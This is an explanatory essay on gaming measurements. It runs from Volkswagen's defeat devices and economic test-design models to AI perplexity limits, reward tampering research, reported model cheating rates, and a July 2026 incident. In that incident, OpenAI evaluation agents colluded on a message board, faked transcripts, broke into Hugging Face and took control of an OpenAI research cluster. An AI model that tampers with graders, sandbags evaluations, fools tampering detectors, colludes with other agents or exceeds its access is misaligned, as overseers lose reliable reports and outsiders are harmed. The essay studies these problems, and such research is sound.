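Until 2015, US and European regulators judged exhaust emissions mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and much less on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device. This was record manipulation, because the software changed the measurements without changing the cars' everyday emissions.

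Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by using portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road in California in 2013. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

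Other makers' cars were also much dirtier on the road. A 2014 ICCT review of road measurements from 15 modern diesels found average emissions of about seven times the European limit. Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads, which at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from those sold shortly before it. The EU changed its laboratory test at the same time, so the road test may not explain the whole drop. The road test also limits temperature and driving style, and a maker could still design a car that is clean only within those limits.

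### A pass mark above the real standard

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out which test is best for a regulator when the manufacturer can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Larger falsifications cost the manufacturer more.

Suppose cars have true scores from −30 to 20, all equally common, and a car meets the emissions limit if its true score is 0 or more. The regulator's gain from approving a car equals the car's true score. Approval is worth $100 million to the maker, and each faked point costs the maker $10 million. If the pass mark is 0, the maker of a car with a true score of −9 spends $90 million to fake nine points and gets the car approved.

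The regulator can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 10. A car at −1 would then need 11 faked points, which cost more than approval is worth. A car at 4 needs six, so its maker spends $60 million and passes. The test now passes every car that meets the limit and no others. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the compliant makers' faking "productive falsification" because it helps the regulator, and they prove that the best test has to induce it.

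If a faked point costs only $4 million, even the highest possible pass mark, 20, is too low to deter every maker. A car at −1 needs 21 faked points, which cost $84 million, and makers of cars down to −5 can also profit. The solution is to approve such a car some of the time when its maker reports honestly. A car at −1 gets a 16% chance of approval, worth $16 million, which is exactly what its maker would gain by faking. The chance falls to 8% at −3 and to zero at −5. This lottery approves only a tenth of the cars between −5 and 0, all of which would pass through faking under a plain pass mark of 20.

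| Cost of faking a point | Pass mark | Chance of approval at the pass mark | Chance for a car at −1 | Regulator's gain, compared with knowing every true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $4 million | 20 | 100% | 16% | 99.6% |
| $2 million | 20 | 80% | 38% | 67% |
| Nothing | none works | | | 0% |

At $2 million a point, the regulator also has to turn away a fifth of the cars at the pass mark. Otherwise cars as bad as −30 could profit from faking, or the regulator would have to give them some chance of approval to deter them. Lowering every car's chance of approval doesn't make the regulator worse off on cars between −20 and 20, because their average score is zero, and it keeps out all the cars below −20.

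The regulator must see only the recommendation to approve or reject. If it saw a score of −1, it would want to reject the car whatever the result of the lottery. When it sees only a recommendation to approve, it is willing to approve the car, because the approved cars are good on average. A public authority might still struggle to explain why it approves some dirty cars by lottery.

The makers of compliant cars also spend an average of $40 million each on faking, at $4 million a point. A 2021 version of *Test Design under Falsification* warns that this cost may harm society, and finds that the best of the tests that leave no reason to falsify makes the tested party better off. Lacker and Weinberg's insurance contracts involve the same waste when they tolerate falsification.

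Volkswagen's software fits this model poorly. Once the software was written, hiding a 35-fold excess cost the company little more than hiding a twofold one, so a stricter laboratory limit would have deterred hardly anyone. A larger gap between laboratory and road emissions is easier to detect, so the expected penalty can rise with the size of the lie, but only if someone measures cars on the road.

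### What detecting falsification adds

The regulator can do better if it can detect how much a maker falsifies, even if it can't tell which results are false. Suppose a maker submits 100 models, 40 clean and 60 dirty, and falsifying results is free. The regulator approves any group of models if at least half are clean. If the test has only two results, pass and fail, the maker falsifies passes for 40 dirty models. The regulator knows this, but half of the passing models are still clean, so it approves every model that passed and gains nothing from the test.

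With a second passing grade, the test gives an A to half the clean models, chosen at random, and a B to the other half. It also gives a B to a random third of the dirty models and fails the rest. If the maker is honest, 20 models get an A, all of them clean, and 40 get a B, half of them clean, so the regulator approves all 60. If the maker fakes any results, the B group becomes less than half clean on average, and the regulator rejects all of it. The maker can then get at most 40 models approved, all with an A, so it does better by staying honest.

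The regulator here approves 40 clean models and 20 dirty ones, and gets half the net gain it would get with perfect information. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, an earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta prove that the best test of this kind always achieves at least half of the perfect-information gain. That test uses a continuous range of passing grades, which lose value gradually as falsification increases. A regulator that could credibly threaten to reject everything after detecting any falsification wouldn't need these grades. They work because the maker knows that it will be in the regulator's own interest to reject models whose grade has been devalued.

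### Giving a gameable score less weight

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study a principal who chooses an amount instead of deciding yes or no. They show that the principal should commit to giving a gameable score less weight than will seem right after seeing the scores.

Suppose a lender wants to match each borrower's credit limit to their true reliability, which varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. It sets the limit at a constant plus b times a credit score. Half the borrowers can't game the score. The others game it more when it counts for more, and add 40b points. If the constant corrects for average gaming, the lender's mean squared error is

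100(1 − b)² + 400b⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between borrowers, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. Taking the score at face value (b = 1) gives an error of 400, four times the error from ignoring the score. The error is smallest, at 46, when the weight b is about 0.42.

But at that weight the gamers add only about 17 points, so the scores are fairly informative and the best estimate of reliability from them would use a weight of 0.59. If borrowers expect the lender to raise the weight, they game more. The two sides settle at a weight of 0.50, which is the best weight for the scores that result when the gamers add 20 points. The error is then 50, so keeping the promise to use the lower weight reduces it by about 8%.

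Gaming does harm in this model because borrowers differ in their ability to game. If every borrower added the same number of points, the lender could subtract them. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that gaming in their own model distorts the result even when everyone's ability to game is known. In the car example, cars at −9 and 0 can both end up at the pass mark.

### Two tests in a row

Many regulators apply more than one test. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a bank that must meet both liquidity and leverage requirements. If the regulator checks liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets for that test and then get rid of them to improve its leverage ratio for the next, which it couldn't do if the regulator tested both together.

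When banks can only fake their ratios, the regulator does better with separate tests in a fixed order. Keeping out every unsound bank requires strict pass marks, which also exclude some sound banks. Separate tests are easier to pass, so they admit more of the sound ones. Suppose passing is worth $10 million, and the regulator sets each mark so far above the real requirement that faking the difference would cost $10 million. An unsound bank then gains nothing by faking. A sound bank that is $3 million short of each mark might spend $3 million on the first test and $6 million on the second, because it has to undo its first adjustment. It passes for $9 million, whereas showing both ratios at once could cost it $17 million.

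If banks respond by really improving, the advice reverses. The regulator should then set the pass marks at the real requirements and test both requirements together, since any bank that passes is sound when it is tested. Under mild conditions, separate tests in a random order work as well. Qiu and Shan assume that the regulator's priority is never to pass an unsound bank, which suits a banking supervisor better than an employer who can dismiss a bad hire. The regulator also has to know whether to expect real improvement or falsification, since a carmaker, for instance, can install either a better catalyst or a defeat device.

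### If nobody knows what faking costs

The main objection to these designs is that the principal must know the cost of falsification. In the car example, a pass mark of 10 is right if a faked point costs $10 million. If a point really costs $8 million, the maker of a car at −2 can fake the 12 points it needs for $96 million. If a point costs $20 million, a car at 4 meets the limit, but its maker can't afford the six points it needs to pass. In their later paper on score-based mechanisms, Perez-Richet and Skreta let the cost depend on an ability that only the tested party knows, but the designer still has to know how common each level of ability is.

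A rough bound on the cost of faking is still useful. A regulator that is sure only that a faked point costs at most $20 million can safely raise the pass mark from 0 to 5, because makers can still afford to get every compliant car to the new mark, but fewer dirty ones. Whenever borrowers differ in their ability to game the score, the best weight for the lender to promise is lower than the weight that will later seem right. How much lower depends on how much the borrowers differ.

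A regulator can raise the cost of falsification without estimating it. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a higher cost never hurts the regulator, and it helps until every compliant car passes and every other car fails. Road tests raise this cost, and independent measurements also show how much falsification occurs.

### A limit on how well AI systems predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a regulatory measure that the tested companies would compute themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, while a 25% chance gives a perplexity of 4. The logarithm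 of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using this measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model is at 0.732.

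A carmaker wants its cars to look cleaner than they are, but a developer facing this limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. The loss is a logarithmic score with its sign flipped. Logarithmic scoring guarantees that honest predictions get the best expected score, but this doesn't give a developer a reason to be honest if it has an outside reason to score badly.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, sets out the argument that developers could game such a limit. A developer can make the loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining, adding other training objectives or leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to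 weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a worse one costs the developer almost nothing. To look weak on an index of many capability tests, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an audit is more likely to catch a lie.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's terms, Kaplan is recommending the test that is harder to falsify. That is a strong argument, even though it comes from a competitor. But developers can compute Pachocki's measure, unlike the index, before reinforcement learning begins, when a warning is more useful.

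*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs. An auditor would notice this at once. A milder version would move a tenth of each plausible token's probability to gibberish. That raises the loss by 0.105 if the logarithms are natural, which is more than the distance from GPT-6.2 Astra to Pachocki's danger zone, and the developer could easily reverse the change after the test.

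A developer can also change its model's loss per token without trying to cheat, through its choice of tokenizer. If a passage has a total loss of 60, a model that splits it into 60 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, and one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a per-token limit. Measuring the loss per character on shared text would fix this particular problem.

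Kaplan's other objections apply even if nobody games the measure. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own models are an example. The index is Anthropic's internal version of a score that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
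| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a flaw in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to pursue the score. Kaplan supports this with a comparison of four Claude models trained through the same later stages, in which those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated audits. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested. It may behave better when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less when their software detected one.

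These objections are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which combines perplexity with other measurements, than against a limit on loss alone. Larsen and colleagues still favour even the simple limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because egregious gaming would probably be discovered and developers could amend the standard. OpenAI doesn't name such a judge in its post. Car manufacturers do most US emissions testing at their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and tests some vehicles itself.

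Auditors of an AI developer would need access to its training code and data. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also train the model briefly to bring out abilities it may be hiding, much as one might test a car on the road. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could do some of this work. But auditors may find it hard to say what counts as gaming. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one because this produces a better model, but its loss would then no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

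## Training an AI system on a reward it can alter

A developer that makes its model look weak on a perplexity test is gaming a score that others use to judge the model. An AI system can also have an incentive to distort a score used to train it, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This score, called the reward, comes from a physical process of sensors, files and programs, some of which the system may be able to reach.

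Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to write a program that sorts customer records. The reward is the share of ten tests that the program passes, and the tests are in a folder that the agent can edit.

| What the agent does | Reward | Does the program work? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a real program | 0.7 | Mostly |
| Writes a program that only returns the ten expected answers | 1.0 | No |
| Gives the tests a false record of what the program produced | 1.0 | No |
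| Replaces the tests with ones that always pass | 1.0 | No |

Returning ten stored answers exploits a badly written reward, because the tests work as the developer built them but ten cases are too few to define sorting. The false record corrupts the input to the reward, as someone may have done by heating the thermometer near Paris. Replacing the tests changes how the reward is computed, much as buying a majority of UMA's votes would. Reward tampering means falsifying the input or changing the computation. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for all three kinds of cheating, so published rates of reward hacking often combine them.

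*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that had permission to edit its own evaluation and replaced the checks with print statements that always pass. The paper's repair acts on the model's internal representations, but the paper acknowledges that restricting permissions is generally simpler. Locking the folder would stop the agent from replacing the tests, but the agent could still store ten answers.

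### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse these incentives in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

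The developer wants the chain to run from the coding agent's action to the program and then to the reward. If the agent can edit the tests, a second chain runs from its action to the tests and then to the reward. In a diagram without this second chain, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the tests, but finding the chain doesn't prove that the agent has such an incentive. For example, it would gain nothing by changing the tests if they already passed every program.

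One way to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function is to have it judge its plans by its current one. Suppose the agent faces ten tasks, and honest work earns 0.7 on each, or 7 in total. If it first replaces the tests that score its work and then submits empty files, it earns 10 under the new tests but 0 under the current ones. An agent that evaluates the whole plan by the current tests therefore has no reason to replace them.

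An agent that judges plans by its present reward function may have a reason to protect that function, even if it is wrong. In a grid world example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.

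The fix is to have the agent plan as if its future actions will still follow the present reward function. It then sees no benefit in preventing a correction, so it walks past the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

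None of this prevents an agent from feeding false data to the current reward function. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the car's location, since an agent that needs accurate beliefs to plan would still believe that the car hadn't moved. But the developer then has to read those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are patterns of numbers inside a neural network.

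The closest practical equivalent for the coding agent is to grade every attempt with an unaltered copy of the tests, stored where the agent can't access it. This works well when the tests are files, but a customer's opinion can't be copied and stored out of the agent's reach.

### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can influence every channel through which it gets feedback. At each step, the agent chooses one action to take and, independently, another to ask a supervisor about. The supervisor scores only the action it is asked about, taking long-term consequences into account, and the agent is trained on that score. This is similar to scoring a forecaster only on predictions that nobody saw before the outcome.

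Suppose the supervisor gives 7 points for fixing the code and 0 for altering the score sheet, but altering the sheet adds 50 points to whatever score the supervisor enters at that step. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, altering the sheet earns 50 points and fixing the code earns 7. Now suppose the agent asks for a score on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it alters the sheet 10% of the time. The extra 50 points are then added to a tenth of the scores, regardless of which action is being scored. This raises the average score for each action by 5, to 12 for fixing the code and 5 for altering the sheet. The gap is still 7, as in the supervisor's original scores, so training favours fixing the code.

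This result depends on tampering raising all scores equally. If it added the 50 points only to questions about altering the sheet, fixing the code would score 7 on average and altering the sheet would score 5. Training would then favour tampering once the agent tampered more than 14% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores its feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

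| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Supervisor scores the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor scores a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent trained on a reward it could not alter disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Separating the choices therefore removed the deliberate tampering, but it lowered the return by about 7%. Most of the improvement in return came from the supervisor's approval, since the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is within the variation between training runs. A second version that used a different learning algorithm still tampered in 12% of episodes and had a return of 11.9.

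The method would probably take more effort with human supervisors. The simulated supervisor had learned from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A person would also have to judge actions that are never carried out, without seeing their results.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent can also act now to raise its score several steps later. Suppose it writes its own tests and then a program, and its reward for the program is the fraction of those tests that pass. A reviewer gives thorough tests 1.0 and easy ones 0.9. The program would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. An agent that maximises its total reward writes easy tests, because the total is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones. If training rewards the test-writing step only with the reviewer's score, the agent does better by writing thorough tests.

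In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the agent maximises only its immediate reward, while an overseer looks ahead and rewards steps that seem useful for the future. In the paper's coding experiment, an agent given ordinary training wrote simple tests and earned high measured rewards, but its programs did poorly on hidden tests. An agent trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.

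In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor checking the rewritten text found almost nothing to penalise. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

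A toy grid world shows the limits more clearly. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box, and the extra point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The MONA agent didn't block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all, and if it planned far enough ahead, it blocked the camera. Even with very inaccurate approval, some intermediate planning horizon let the agent complete the task without blocking the camera.

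The overseer must also judge the plan in advance. When the researchers instead based approval on how the loan decisions turned out under a fixed copy of the model, the trained model used nationality again. An overseer who can't learn from outcomes may reject good plans that nobody understands yet, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which Go experts first took for a blunder. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as storing the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present systems, where they think the loss of performance outweighs the benefit.

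### Telling real success from faked success

A developer who can't remove the incentive to tamper can try to detect tampering afterwards. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing such detectors. In one, short programs act on a vault that contains a diamond, and three measurements are meant to indicate whether the diamond is still there. Among the harder training programs for which all three measurements indicated that it was, the diamond was missing in one in five.

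The detector's developer knows whether the diamond is in the vault only for simple programs that can't tamper with the measurements. For other programs, the developer has only the measurements. A model trained on these learns to predict whether the vault will look full, and a convincing fake makes it look as full as a real diamond does. Roger and colleagues hoped that a model good at predicting measurements would also represent the diamond internally, and that a detector could find this representation.

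Each detector's score was how often it ranked a real success above a faked one, so guessing gives 50%. Several methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On stories about an AI system told to make a profit, the best method was far from perfect, and some baselines did worse than guessing. On programs that passed all their tests but might still be wrong, which is the coding agent's problem, no method did much better than the baselines.

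One of the better methods looked for cases where the measurements disagreed, since a failed attempt to tamper with them may alter only some. The method needs such failures to learn from, and a more capable system may make fewer of them.

Even a good tampering detector can stop working if developers use it in training. Uesato and colleagues trained one that caught all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector. It is therefore safer to use a detector to test whether a system should be released, or to find flaws in the scoring program that developers can fix.

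### How often models cheat

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 1% of attempts and that retraining did not eliminate it. The review also warns that ordinary training may not resemble this artificial series of tasks.

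AI systems soon cheated without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench, where it could see the whole scoring program. In one case it replaced the program with one that always gave full marks.

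METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat, running one task 20 times with each version of the instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 70% when told not to reward hack. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. People paid to take the same tests almost never cheated in comparable ways.

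*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects later results. The December figures in the table come from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | What the testers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Cheating on HCAST | 0.7% |
| o3 (2025) | Cheating on RE-Bench | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Attempts to cheat on an early version of MirrorCode | about 80% |
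| Claude Opus 4.8 Max (June 2026) | Successful solutions that the model looked up | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (December 2026) | Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios | 62.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks and definitions differ. Looking up a published solution, for example, doesn't alter the scoring. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also a case in which an agent freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using. Findings also differ on whether more capable models cheat more.

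The December results suggest that developers can reduce cheating substantially, since the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Both rates in the table are consistent with 250 runs per model, which would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in two. METR warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious cheating calls for closer checks, because training against it may leave subtler cheating in place. Only months before Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI agents had targeted the scoring of their own evaluation.

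### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

Training a model on exploitable tasks may also change how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

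Researchers found an odd but effective fix called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly doesn't go on to misbehave in other ways. One explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to disregard what its developers want.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to exploit them. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. The researchers also measured misbehaviour in other settings, including one where the model could blackmail someone to prevent monitoring and one where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but with inoculation prompts it stayed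 close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same permission beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36), although a developer who had only asked the model about its views would have expected lower scores.

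Inoculation prompting is promising, but the evidence is mixed. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Researchers deliberately made cheating easy in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about the consequences of cheating than about how often ordinary training produces it.

The harm can build up further in agents that improve their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit whatever an earlier version changed. If a coding agent weakened its tests once, every successor would have the weaker tests too.

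### Do trained systems want reward?

Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that maximise reward, but Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems need not do so. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so a coding agent that earned its rewards by writing good programs may have learned the habit of writing good programs. If it never tampered during training, training never reinforced tampering. It could understand that editing the tests would raise its score and still have no inclination to do it.

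The argument is sound within its limits, and it explains why an incentive in a diagram doesn't guarantee tampering. METR's results are also compatible with it. Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so o3's cheating there could be a habit it learned in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test that separates the two possibilities. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model acts from habit, a new belief about the grader should have little effect on its behaviour.

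| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed what it believed the grader wanted over what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

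This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce systems that pursue a grader's approval. It doesn't show that released models do so to the same degree, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training and the tests mostly involved coding. It also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that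 Fable 5 was using information about the grader to score well, though awareness of a grader isn't in itself cheating.

Tampering can also keep a system from learning its task even when the system shows no fixation on reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained small agents in a grid world with an extra, internally generated reward, and all 20 learned the task. When the researchers added an action that let agents refill this reward themselves, only 4 of 20 learned the task. Late in training, the agents used the refill on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected if they had chosen actions at random.

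## The July 2026 evaluation in which AI agents went after the scoring

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent days trying to deceive the scoring program of ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can hack, and broke into another company's systems in the process. Each agent in the evaluation gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that serves as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability.

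Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating. But they could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

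### From a request for help to a break-in

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that needed a missing file left notes in the package service asking other agents for it. Some agents later reached the internet. On June 27, staff investigating an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7.

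Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the next six days in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a new message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

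Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned a pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts, the logs of their actions, to see how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to make a false success look genuine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this work could not have improved their scores.

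Some agents hurt their own chances of success in order to help the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. It believed it had little to lose because it had already spoiled its transcript by looking at the correct flag.

The search for clues led to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 10, an agent found working login credentials that users had exposed online. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They reached 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to the evaluation on July 20.

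By then, agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, gaining administrator control of one of its research clusters on July 19. In a separate run that day, agents from a different unreleased model regained control of the package service by using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's later account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), describes five agents that built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

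### What the evaluation assumed

The agents worked on three of the four points of attack and may have distorted the fourth without meaning to.

| Point of attack | What the evaluation assumed | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| The event (a break-in) | An agent attacks the program it is given | Built easier versions of many programs, though there is no evidence that any replaced a real target |
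| The record (flag and transcript) | A correct flag proves a break-in, and the transcript shows what the agent did | Worked out flags without a break-in, and faked command results in at least 96 transcripts |
| The judgement (scorer) | Agents cannot see or change it | Learned part of the command that runs it, and on July 19 changed evaluation settings and retrieved grading code |
| The decision (which safeguards a model needs) | Scores show what one agent can do alone | Pooled the work of about 1,200 agents |

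Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered faking transcripts in order to fool people. The agents aimed to fool an automated scorer, and they don't seem to have been trying to influence the decision that OpenAI would base on the scores.

### Answers or scoring rules?

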